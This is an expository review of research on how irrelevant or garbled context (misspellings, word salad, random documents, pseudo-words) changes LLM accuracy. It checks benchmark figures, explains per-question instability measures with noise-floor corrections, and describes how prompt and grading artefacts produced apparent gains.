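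The clean golden document also seems to stay in the context when the noise consists of spelling errors, since the paper describes each noisy condition as the golden context plus the noise. The scores support this reading, because at an error rate of 0.8, which would make almost any text unreadable, Llama3-8B still answered 70.33% of the RGB questions correctly, compared with 47.00% when it had no documents. The losses from spelling errors in NoiserBench therefore probably come from having damaged text next to good evidence. We can infer little from them about how a model performs when its only evidence is damaged.

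### The main scores

Wu and colleagues tested eight models: Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Vicuna-13B and Baichuan2-13B. All date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows two of the models' average accuracy over the seven existing datasets, and the change in percentage points from their accuracy with the golden document alone.

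| Documents in the context | Llama3-8B | Change | Qwen2-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden document alone | 86.57 | | 86.46 | |
| With spelling errors | 83.99 | −2.58 | 83.82 | −2.64 |
| With URLs and code | 86.91 | +0.34 | 88.11 | +1.65 |
| With word salad | 89.89 | +3.32 | 88.11 | +1.65 |
| With unrelated documents | 88.73 | +2.16 | 86.60 | +0.14 |
| With related documents that lack the answer | 85.37 | −1.20 | 83.65 | −2.81 |
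| With false documents | 45.58 | −40.99 | 33.96 | −52.50 |

False documents did by far the most damage. Garbled text had small effects by comparison, and Wu and colleagues used these results to class word salad, datatype noise and unrelated documents as beneficial.

Anyone who quotes these results for a single dataset should calculate the gaps from the scores, because some of the gaps in the paper are wrong:

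| Model, dataset and noise | Golden alone | With noise | Printed gap | Correct gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, NQ, word salad | 93.06 | 96.65 | +0.65 | +3.59 |
| Llama3-8B, RGB, word salad | 80.00 | 83.00 | +1.33 | +3.00 |
| Qwen2-7B, RGB, URLs and code | 76.33 | 84.33 | +9.00 | +8.00 |
| Qwen2-7B, TempQA, word salad | 94.62 | 97.85 | +1.23 | +3.23 |

The first row matters most because it affects Llama3-8B's average gain from word salad. If the printed gap is correct, the score for the golden document alone would be about 96, and the average gain would shrink from 3.32 points to about 2.5. But the overall averages are consistent with a score of 93.06 if NQ contributed about 807 questions instead of the stated 500. NQ scores move in steps of about 0.12 points, which also suggests roughly 800 questions.

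The averages for PriorQA are wrong as well. The paper gives an average of 79.93% for the eight models when given no documents, but their individual scores average 84.55%. Before relying on any figure, a tester should check it against the version Wu and colleagues published in the 2025 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Whether word salad was beneficial

The gains were uneven across the seven datasets. With word salad, Llama3-8B answered about 97 more of the roughly 2,900 questions correctly, 38 of them from 2WikiMQA. Qwen2-7B answered 48 more correctly, 29 of them from 2WikiMQA. Both models did slightly worse on StrategyQA.

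Unrelated but well-formed documents raised Llama3-8B's score on 2WikiMQA by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.6 points from word salad, so word salad probably didn't help because it lacks meaning. Both kinds of noise add text around the golden document, which may change how the model reads the prompt or writes its answer.

Wu and colleagues also report results for all eight models on RGB, where word salad raised the average from 72.21% to 79.71%, a gain of 7.50 points. Most of that gain comes from Llama2-13B, which rose from 29.33% to 72.33%. The other seven models gained between 0.67 and 3.67 points, with an average of 2.4 points, or about seven of the 300 questions.

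Llama2-13B's low score is suspicious. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model did little better than chance even when its context contained the answer. With no documents it scored 17.00%, which is worse than guessing. Word salad contains no information about the question, so the model must have been able to use the golden document all along, and something else was keeping its score down. One likely cause is that it gave answers in a form the grader couldn't read, or chose "Uncertain" too often. Its score on PriorQA suggests a similar problem. Without documents, it recognised false premises in 21% of questions, while every other model did so in at least 90%.

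The same model dominates a further experiment, in which Wu and colleagues combined word salad with spelling errors at increasing rates on RGB. The table shows how many points word salad added at each rate:

| Rate of spelling errors | Gain, all eight models | Gain without Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Word salad at a rate of 0.6 lowered the scores of four of the eight models, although the paper concludes that it consistently improves performance. Llama3-70B scored 76.00% with clean text and 82.00% with spelling errors at a rate of 0.6, a larger gain than it got from word salad. By the same reasoning, heavy misspelling would count as beneficial for this model. A more cautious reading is that scores on 300 questions can vary by several points for reasons that have little to do with the type of noise.

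The label given to unrelated documents depends heavily on which models are tested. These documents helped Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on average, but on RGB they lowered the average score of the eight models by about 10 points, and Vicuna-13B's score fell from 80.33% to 52.00%. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are more easily misled and that larger ones benefit, though Llama3-70B answered only one more question correctly on RGB.

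The evidence that datatype noise helps is stronger on RGB. It raised the scores of all eight models, and the average gain is still 5.2 points without Llama2-13B. But ChatGPT had the question and answer when it generated this noise. The prompt suggests that the documents with URLs and code are edited copies of the evidence, in which case the context contains the answer more than once. Repetition seems to help. In a control experiment with Llama3-8B on 2WikiMQA, Wu and colleagues varied how much answer-bearing text the context repeated, and the score without noise rose from 79.80% to as much as 83.40%. Word salad, which repeats nothing, still added between 6.4 and 7.6 points in that experiment.

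Wu and colleagues compared results with and without the noise using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the direction and relative size of paired differences. The p-value was below 0.005 for both types of noise and both main models, so chance is unlikely to explain the higher scores in those comparisons. The test can't separate the effect of meaningless words from that of a longer context or a change in the form of the answers.

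### Explanations for the gains

Wu and colleagues propose that beneficial noise leads to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and greater confidence in the golden document. To test the first two ideas, people compared 100 pairs of answers from each of the seven datasets. On average, they found the reasoning clearer with noise in 37 of the 100 pairs and clearer without it in 31, and the format better with noise in 26 and better without it in 23. They saw no real difference in the rest.

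These results are close. If all 700 pairs count as independent, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for reasoning and about 0.26 for format. Neither is strong evidence, and the small difference in format can't account for a jump like Llama2-13B's. That model may have had a formatting problem of its own, which an average over datasets wouldn't show.

To assess confidence, they measured the uncertainty of four models' outputs, which was generally lower with word salad or datatype noise. This is compatible with their explanation, but a model can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

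Wu and colleagues then estimated how strongly each document influenced the output, using gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would alter the model's error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the golden document scored 0.67 when word salad surrounded it, and the four meaningless documents scored 0.45, 0.23, 0.58 and 0.60. They take this as a sign that word salad helps the model focus on the evidence. The golden document scored highest, but one of the meaningless documents was only 0.07 behind. With false documents instead of word salad, the golden document scored 0.28, which shows that false documents distract a model more than word salad does, but not that word salad is better than no noise.

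The paper also prints four examples in which a model answers wrongly without the beneficial noise and correctly with it. Two of them have faults. In one, a question about an earl's grandfather, the options include "Uncertain" twice and omit the false answer that the model names in its explanation.

In the other faulty example, the question is whether 200 men lying end to end could cover the base of the Great Pyramid. According to the golden document, the base is 756 feet long and the average man is 5 feet 9 inches tall. Two hundred such men would stretch 1,150 feet, so they could cover its length, but the answer key has "False". Llama3-8B first answered "True" and switched to "False" after the noise was added, which the paper counts as an improvement. Two examples are too few to show how common such errors are in the benchmark, but they are reason enough to read a sample of the questions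 before trusting a gain of 2 or 3 points.

Shi and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation for a related effect. Their run of slashes raised the average scores of all six models they tested on two sets of math problems. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and from 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain equals about one and a half problems.

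Their explanation starts with attention, the step in which a model combines information from the tokens it has read. The weights in this combination add up to 1. Each slash takes a little weight, so the original tokens keep only a fraction, λ, of what they had. Because the slashes are nearly identical, they all push the result in roughly the same direction:

new output = λ × old output + a nearly constant shift

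According to Shi and colleagues, this leaves fewer values close to zero in the next stage of the model's first layer, and the stronger signals help the model reason. They also moved near-zero values directly, without adding slashes, and report similar gains, which supports the mechanism for repeated symbols. Word salad consists of many different words, which would not all push in the same direction, so the derivation would need further work to apply to it. The effect also depends on the length, type and position of the meaningless tokens. If a tester chooses the length that scores best on the test questions, some of the gain comes from that choice.

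Wu and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary and say future work should examine attention in each layer of the model and cover more kinds of task, especially complex reasoning, where errors can build up from step to step. In their one experiment outside question answering, they used a different kind of noise, changing numbers or operators in two worked examples of mathematical problems. GPT-3.5-turbo's average score rose from 51.6% to about 58%. They compare this to adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately difficult inputs, although a prompt, unlike training, doesn't change the model's weights.

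*The Powerless Noise* (2026) later cast doubt on a similar claim about random documents, finding that the gain could appear or vanish with small changes to the prompt and the limit on answer length.

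## Measuring the effect question by question

NoiserBench measures each type of noise by its effect on a model's average score. But an average can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change, because new errors can cancel out new correct answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for such changes by putting long blocks of pseudo-words in front of questions from four benchmarks. On one benchmark, gpt-4.1's average accuracy stayed at 78.0% with the noise, but its accuracy on the 10% of questions most harmed by the noise fell by about 20 percentage points.

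Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, raise a similar problem with tests of agents. An agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same success rate as one that fails at random. Yet their own score for robustness to reworded instructions is a ratio of two average accuracies, capped at 1, so an agent would get a perfect score if rewording made it fail some tasks and pass equally many others that it had failed before.

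### Instability and worst-tail degradation

Zhang and colleagues start from the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly. For question i, they write s(i,0) for this probability in the clean condition and s(i,j) for the probability with noise context j in front of the question. With M different contexts, the change for question i is:

Δ(i) = [s(i,1) + s(i,2) + … + s(i,M)] / M − s(i,0)

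A negative value means that the noise hurt. The mean of Δ(i) over all N questions is Δ, the ordinary change in accuracy. Two further measures use the same values in a different way:

- Instability (INS) is the mean size of the change, ignoring its direction: INS = [|Δ(1)| + |Δ(2)| + … + |Δ(N)|] / N.
- Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the mean loss among the questions that noise hurt most. The tester sorts the questions by Δ(i), takes the lowest tenth, averages their changes and reverses the sign.

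Here is a small example with ten questions:

| Question | Clean | With noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| 3 to 10 | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |

The average change is 0, so a report of accuracy alone would show no effect. INS is (0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The worst tenth is question 1, so WTD is 0.5.

A reader can use Δ and INS to work out how much of the change was improvement. Gains contribute (INS + Δ) / 2 to the average, and losses contribute (INS − Δ) / 2. In the example, both are 0.05.

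INS doesn't measure how erratic a model is under constant conditions, so a question that the model gets right half the time, with or without noise, adds nothing to it. INS can also miss some of the effect of a single context, because the formula averages over the contexts before taking the absolute value. If one block of pseudo-words raises a question's accuracy by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, the recorded change is zero.

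### Why chance makes both measures positive

A language model normally draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time whether or not the context contains pseudo-words. A tester who asks it once in each condition will still get one right answer and one wrong answer 18% of the time.

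Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, show how badly single answers can mislead. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. Across three upgrade paths, they found 202 cases in which a question had become reliably harder for the newer model. When they picked one answer at random from each model, only 87 of these cases showed a change from right to wrong. Another 88 such changes appeared where the full data didn't establish a decline.

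Zhang and colleagues therefore asked every question 20 times in the clean condition and 20 times with noise, twice for each of ten contexts. The share of correct answers in each condition estimates the probability of a correct answer. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate for any one question. If a model is right in 18 of 20 clean trials, it has to fall to 11 of 20 with noise before a Fisher exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives a p-value below 0.05. The design is better at estimating INS and WTD over hundreds of questions than at proving that accuracy on a particular question changed.

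Chance also pushes both measures above zero when the noise has no effect. INS ignores whether each change is a rise or a fall, so random changes add up instead of cancelling. WTD selects the largest falls, some of which happen by chance. If a model gets each of ten questions right half the time in both conditions, with 20 trials per condition, the expected INS is about 0.125 and the expected WTD is about 0.24. That INS is higher than in the example above, where the noise did affect two questions.

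The noise floor is the value that each measure would be expected to have through chance alone. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by resampling the clean answers:

1. Take the 20 clean answers to a question, each marked right or wrong.
2. Draw 20 of these marks at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and treat them as a pretend clean condition.
3. Draw ten more groups of two marks in the same way and treat them as answers given with ten contexts.
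4. Do this for every question and calculate INS and WTD from the pretend data.
5. Repeat the process 1,000 times and average the results.

Every pretend answer comes from the clean condition, so any difference between the groups is due to chance. They then subtract the floor from the measured value. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the correction changed the results in percentage points as follows:

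| Model | INS measured | Floor | INS corrected | WTD measured | Floor | WTD corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 |

Chance accounts for about half of what they measured for gpt-5.5. A tester who skipped the correction would report twice the instability.

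Subtracting the floor is a rough correction, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It can remove too much when a question's accuracy truly falls by, say, 50 points. Sampling error then makes the measured fall larger about as often as smaller, so it adds almost nothing to INS, but the correction still deducts something for that question. The correction can also remove too little, because a question whose 20 clean answers are all correct contributes nothing to the floor, although its true accuracy might be 95%.

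They checked WTD with a second method that avoids both problems. They split the answers into halves, used one half to pick the worst tenth of the questions and measured the loss on those questions in the other half. A question that landed in the worst tenth by bad luck will usually recover in the other half. This method gave a higher WTD in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, it gave 12.0 for gpt-5.5, 29.0 for gpt-5.4 and 51.8 for Mistral-Large-3. The corrected WTD values are therefore more likely to understate the damage than to exaggerate it.

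Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, because this can shift the average score and increase the differences between questions. It would also distort INS. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. On a true-or-false question, a drop from 55% to 45% in the probability of the correct answer would therefore count as a fall from 100% to 0%, while a drop from 95% to 55% would not show at all. Miller prefers to read the probability of the correct answer directly, which removes prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour. This works only when the tester has access to the probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first.

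### What pseudo-words did to eight models

The contexts were ten 10,000-token blocks of pseudo-words. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (short questions about facts). Zhang and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from each set except GPQA-Diamond, which had only 190 left after they removed questions that might set off the providers' abuse filters. They collected 40 answers to each of the 1,690 questions from each model, for a total of 67,600 answers per model.

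They turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level where a model didn't allow that, and asked for an answer with a brief explanation. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, graded the replies, so some of the recorded changes could be grading errors. These are the results for MMLU-Pro, with INS and WTD corrected for the noise floor:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
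| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Four of the eight averages moved by 0.3 points or less, yet the WTD of those four models ranges from 10.0 to 21.4. Mistral-Large-3's average did fall, by 3.6 points, but this understates the drop on the worst 50 questions, where accuracy fell by almost 50 points.

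Scores on most questions hardly changed. The tenth of questions with the largest gains and the tenth with the largest losses together account for 88.3% of the total change. Gains and losses weren't always balanced, and a high INS doesn't show whether the noise helped or hurt. On GPQA, gemini-3.1-flash-lite had the highest INS in the study, 13.6, but its average rose by 8.5 points. By the formula above, gains contributed about 11 points and losses about 2.5. Mistral-Large-3 had an INS of 11.3 on the same questions and a WTD of 53.2.

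The gap in WTD between gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro is too large for the choice of questions to explain. With the split-half method, the 95% confidence interval for WTD runs from 5.8 to 18.4 for gpt-5.5 and from 19.9 to 38.1 for gpt-5.4. On SimpleQA, gpt-5.4 had the lower WTD, but the intervals overlap.

Some of the affected questions are very easy. One is to calculate 22 / 2 + 9, and the correct option is H, 20. In a clean trial, gpt-5.4 began its reply with "A. 19", worked out that the sum was 20 and changed its answer to H. With pseudo-words in front of the question, it again began with 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer. For a question about the Champions League, the clean answer correctly gives Liverpool as runner-up in its group, but the answer with noise gives Napoli.

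Zhang and colleagues had gpt-5.5 compare right and wrong answers to the questions on which gpt-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. Where accuracy fell, gpt-5.5 classed 62% of the errors on MMLU-Pro as miscalculations and 96% of those on SimpleQA as false facts. The noise sometimes helped a model interpret the question correctly. On MMLU-Pro, answering the wrong question accounted for 21% of the errors that disappeared, compared with 6% of the new ones.

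### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that the same questions are fragile for every model, which would have let a tester find them once and reuse the list. They correlated the changes for each pair of models, and the mean correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. If two models each have a list of their 50 worst-hit questions out of 500, about five questions would be on both lists by chance. Zhang and colleagues report an overlap for MMLU-Pro that corresponds to about eight.

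Random measurement error lowers correlations, so the researchers checked whether it could explain the zero correlation between models. They split each model's answers into halves and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other. On MMLU-Pro, these correlations averaged 0.73, which means that a model's pattern of changes is largely repeatable. With measurements this reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

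Three models judged whether each question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information. Their judgments didn't predict the size or direction of the change in gpt-5.4's accuracy either.

The model's own uncertainty predicted the size of the change better. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the clean accuracy on the question, so it is highest when the model gets the question right half the time. Its correlation with the size of the change was 0.66 when they calculated both from the same answers, but this result is inflated because a lucky or unlucky run of clean answers affects both numbers. When they used separate answers for each, the correlation fell to 0.21, about half of the maximum observable with so few trials. Uncertainty did not predict whether the noise would help or hurt.

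*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered versions of French questions and sorted the originally correct answers by how far the model's first choice was ahead of its second. In all six models, the quarter of answers with the narrowest leads changed from right to wrong most often.

Still, a tester can't necessarily rely on the model's confidence to spot the damage. When Qwen3-14B answered with 40% to 50% confidence, its average confidence was about 46% for both the original and the heavily altered questions, but its accuracy was 51% on the originals and 34% on the altered ones.

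### The kind and length of the context

Zhang and colleagues used gpt-5.4 to compare pseudo-words with their three other kinds of context: random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions with their answers. The web pages were ordinary educational text, joined to a length of up to 10,000 tokens. For the earlier questions, they built a 20-turn conversation in which the model answered other items from the same benchmark.

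All four kinds of context changed individual answers on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS on both, probably because they look most like the task. This matters to anyone who asks a long series of unrelated questions in one conversation. Pseudo-words had the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA, so a ranking of noise types from one benchmark may not hold on another.

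When one kind of noisy context changed a model's results on a question, other kinds tended to change them too. The mean correlation between the changes caused by different contexts was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. It was 0.70 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which the researchers ran on their own machines. They could read that model's answer probabilities directly, so sampling error didn't weaken the correlation.

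Even ten tokens of pseudo-words, or about three words, had a measurable effect on MMLU-Pro. Longer contexts generally did more damage. The WTD of gpt-5.4 kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, but that of gpt-5.5 levelled off after 100.

The length of the context also changed which questions it affected. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. For gpt-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. Testing with a short context is therefore a poor way to find the questions that a long one will affect, even if both give a similar INS.

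### Reasoning effort

The main results come from models that answered with little or no reasoning. Low reasoning effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, bringing it close to gpt-5.5. At this setting, gpt-5.4 used about 130 reasoning tokens per question, and its clean accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Raising effort from medium to high did not lower WTD further for either model.

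For gpt-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They asked the model to think step by step before answering, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. The table compares the results with those from the standard prompt:

| Benchmark | INS, standard | INS, step by step | WTD, standard | WTD, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
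| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| HLE | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The standard prompt may make the models look more fragile than they would be in a careful application. It asks for an answer with an explanation, and in the examples the model usually picks an option before doing the calculation. Working step by step gives it a chance to get the arithmetic right first. Consistent with this, gpt-5.4 at high effort made hardly any new calculation errors, but it still sometimes misread a question or applied the wrong rule. Working in steps helps less with factual recall, which could explain the smaller improvement on SimpleQA.

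The noise can shorten the reasoning. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b used an average of 2,041 reasoning tokens on a clean question and 1,631 when pseudo-words preceded it, a drop of a fifth. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

### Stage of training

Zhang and colleagues also asked when during training a model becomes sensitive to noise. They used Olmo 3, whose makers have published copies from many points in its training. They tested it on the original MMLU questions with contexts of 1,000 tokens. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct option, so there was no sampling error to correct for.

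INS and WTD rose during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text. Some rise was inevitable, because a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% can't lose more than 25 points on any question. The changes in later stages are more informative. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, changed accuracy only modestly but made the model much less stable. Direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies, then raised both accuracy and instability.

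Two other model families show the same rise after instruction tuning:

| Model | Version | Clean accuracy (%) | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Base | 72.5 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 73.8 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B | Base | 58.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 78.5 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

The tuned gemma model has more accuracy to lose, which may explain part of its higher WTD. That explanation doesn't work for Qwen, whose accuracy barely changed. One weakness of the comparison is that the tuned models received the questions in their own chat format, while base models without such a format got a generic one.

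Tuning can also change which questions are affected. The changes on individual questions had a correlation of 0.01 between the base and tuned versions of gemma, as low as between unrelated models. Testing a base model therefore can't replace testing the version that people will use.

The training data may also affect INS, though the evidence is weak because there is only one model per mixture. One Olmo checkpoint had an INS of 5.0 and an accuracy of 25%. Further training on questions and answers raised its INS to 6.5, while training on mathematics and code raised it to 5.2. Accuracy rose to between 43% and 45% in both cases. The mixture that Olmo's makers chose for the final model gave the highest accuracy, 47.4%, and the highest INS, 6.9.

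### Cost, low scores and newer models

Measuring each question separately is expensive. One model's noisy condition on one benchmark takes 500 questions × 20 trials × 10,000 tokens, or 100 million input tokens. That costs $500 at the standard price of $5 per million on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page. The answers from both conditions add about $70 at the output price of $30 per million. Contexts of 100 tokens would cut the input cost of the pseudo-words from $500 to $5. On MMLU-Pro, these shorter contexts would have been enough to find gpt-5.5's full WTD, but they would have missed much of gpt-5.4's.

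Running fewer trials per question also saves money, but the loss of precision depends on what the tester wants to measure. For the average score, a few trials per question give most of the available gain in precision. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average there, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. INS and WTD depend on the estimate for each question, so they need many more trials.

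A model can look stable because its clean accuracy is low. On HLE, gpt-4.1 had an INS of 1.0 and a WTD of 5.4, but its clean accuracy was only 3.8%. Its WTD could not have exceeded 38 even if it had lost every correct answer and all of them had been in the worst tenth. Reports should always give clean accuracy next to INS and WTD.

Very high scores cause the opposite problem, since a model that always answers correctly has no room to improve and may be too confident for noise to change its answers. When Xu and Wu looked for benchmarks to measure changes between the three GPT versions, they tried 30 questions from MMLU-Pro. Only two of the questions produced a score between 10% and 90% from any of the models. Xu and Wu had set reasoning to medium, so this doesn't contradict the accuracy of about 80% that Zhang and colleagues measured without reasoning. A test of strong models with reasoning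 turned on will need harder questions.

Stronger models have come out since the test. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra may well handle pseudo-words better than gpt-5.5, but a high average score isn't enough to show that it does.

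Some evidence from a different task suggests that newer models still change individual answers when their context changes. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) varied the labelled examples that models saw before they judged each picture. The flip rate was 36.7% for gpt-5.6-terra and 11.4% for Claude Fable 5, the most stable model in the test. It was 29% for gemma-4-31b and 32% for qwen3.5-flash, although their overall scores hardly changed. These rates include ordinary variation between runs, which for some of the OpenAI models was almost as large as the effect of the examples.

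## Checking whether an apparent gain or robustness is real

INS and WTD measure how much a model's answers change when a tester adds noise. An answer can change without the model getting better or worse at the task, for example because the length limit cut it off or the grader read the wrong part of the reply. A score can also stay high under heavy noise because the model memorized the question from its training data.

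### Random documents that seemed to help

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported that adding random documents to a RAG system's context raised accuracy by up to 35%. They took questions from Natural Questions and documents from about 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. They tested Llama2-7B, Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2, which were small models even at the time.

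The prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. The software stopped every reply after 15 tokens. A reply counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers, letter for letter.

The 35% is a relative gain from one setting, in which Llama2 received the retriever's four highest-ranked passages, whether or not they contained the answer. Its accuracy rose from 18.66% to 25.30%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, when fifteen random passages came before them.

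In another experiment, the golden document came directly before the question, after any random documents. MPT's score rose from 21.48% to 29.30% with four random documents. Llama2's score fell from 56.42% to 48.62% with one random document, but rose to 58.59% with fourteen. Falcon scored lower with any number of random documents than with none. When the golden document came first and eighteen random documents separated it from the question, Llama2 scored 34.66%.

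Cuconasu and colleagues also replaced the Wikipedia passages with other material. Adding fifteen Reddit posts to four retrieved passages raised Llama2's score to 27.86%. Adding fifteen texts made of random words raised it to 26.34%, which was slightly higher than the score with Wikipedia text.

They suggested that random documents spread the model's attention more widely, since other researchers had linked very concentrated attention to garbled output. Their measure of this spread, the entropy of the attention weights, tripled when they added random documents. They did not consider the question settled, but they recommended retrieving three to five documents and filling the rest of the context with random ones, which would make every request longer and more expensive.

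The scores without noise were a warning sign. The four retrieved passages contained an accepted answer for 47.84% of the questions, yet Llama2 answered only 18.66% correctly. MPT scored 21.48% with the golden document, not far above its 12.05% with no documents. When a model fails this often even though its context contains the answer, something other than missing evidence may be causing the errors, and any change that relieves that problem will look like a benefit.

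### How the gain disappeared

*The Powerless Noise*, a reproduction by researchers at the University of Amsterdam, first repeated the original experiments and found the same effect. Adding fifteen random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama2's score from 18.73% to 26.13%. With the golden document next to the question, adding six random documents raised MPT's score from 18.13% to 26.81%.

The researchers then tested the models with 16-bit weights. Cuconasu and colleagues had compressed the weights to 4 bits each to save memory, which might have distorted attention. The researchers concluded that compression was not the main cause of the gain. The results for MPT support this, because its gain was just as large at 16 bits, but the results for Llama2 do not. At 16 bits, adding fourteen random documents lowered Llama2's score from 60.89% to 53.58% in one experiment and left it at about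 61% in another, so its small gain with the golden document may have depended on compression.

Newer models were then tested with the original prompt and 15-token limit. Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all did best with the golden document alone and lost between 2.6 and 7.3 points when fourteen random documents were added. Llama3-8B scored 14.62% with the golden document alone and 68.72% with twelve random ones added, an apparent gain of 54 points.

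Placeholder text in the replies explains most of this. With the golden document alone, 73.6% of Llama3's outputs contained text such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Llama3 seems to have continued the prompt as if it were a worksheet with a blank to fill in. The grader marked 98.5% of these outputs wrong. By a rough calculation, about half of the remaining outputs were correct.

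Other outputs failed for different reasons. A model was asked where the surname Mora comes from and had a document that called it a Spanish surname, but it used up its 15 tokens on "The answer can be found in Document" and the start of the document's title. A model asked about the Yellow Rose of Texas replied "Emily Morgan" and then added "NO-RES". The golden document said Emily Morgan was another name for Emily D. West, but the grader accepted only "Emily D. West".

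The researchers then fixed these problems one after another. They began with the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in this format, but the original experiment had supplied the prompt as plain text. They then raised the limit to 100 tokens. Finally, they shortened the instruction so that it asked the model to extract the answer but no longer mentioned five tokens or "NO-RES". The table shows accuracy with the golden document alone and with fourteen random documents added:

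| Settings | Llama2, none | Llama2, fourteen | Change | Llama3, none | Llama3, fourteen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15 tokens | 60.91 | 61.03 | +0.1 | 14.62 | 67.93 | +53.3 |
| Plus chat template | 9.10 | 22.87 | +13.8 | 67.53 | 35.15 | −32.4 |
| Plus 100 tokens | 54.67 | 68.93 | +14.3 | 77.74 | 80.77 | +3.0 |
| Plus plainer instruction | 81.31 | 78.93 | −2.4 | 87.03 | 85.08 | −2.0 |

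The measured effect of random documents on Llama3 ranged from a gain of 53 points to a loss of 32, although the kind of noise never changed. The loss was as misleading as the gain. With the chat template, a 15-token limit cut off 46.0% of Llama3's wrong answers when there were no random documents and 73.6% when there were fourteen. Someone who tested only this setting would have reported that random documents do severe harm.

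Llama2 still gained 14 points after the limit rose to 100 tokens. When it received only the golden document, 51.7% of its wrong outputs contained "NO-RES". The gain disappeared when the instruction no longer offered "NO-RES" as an option.

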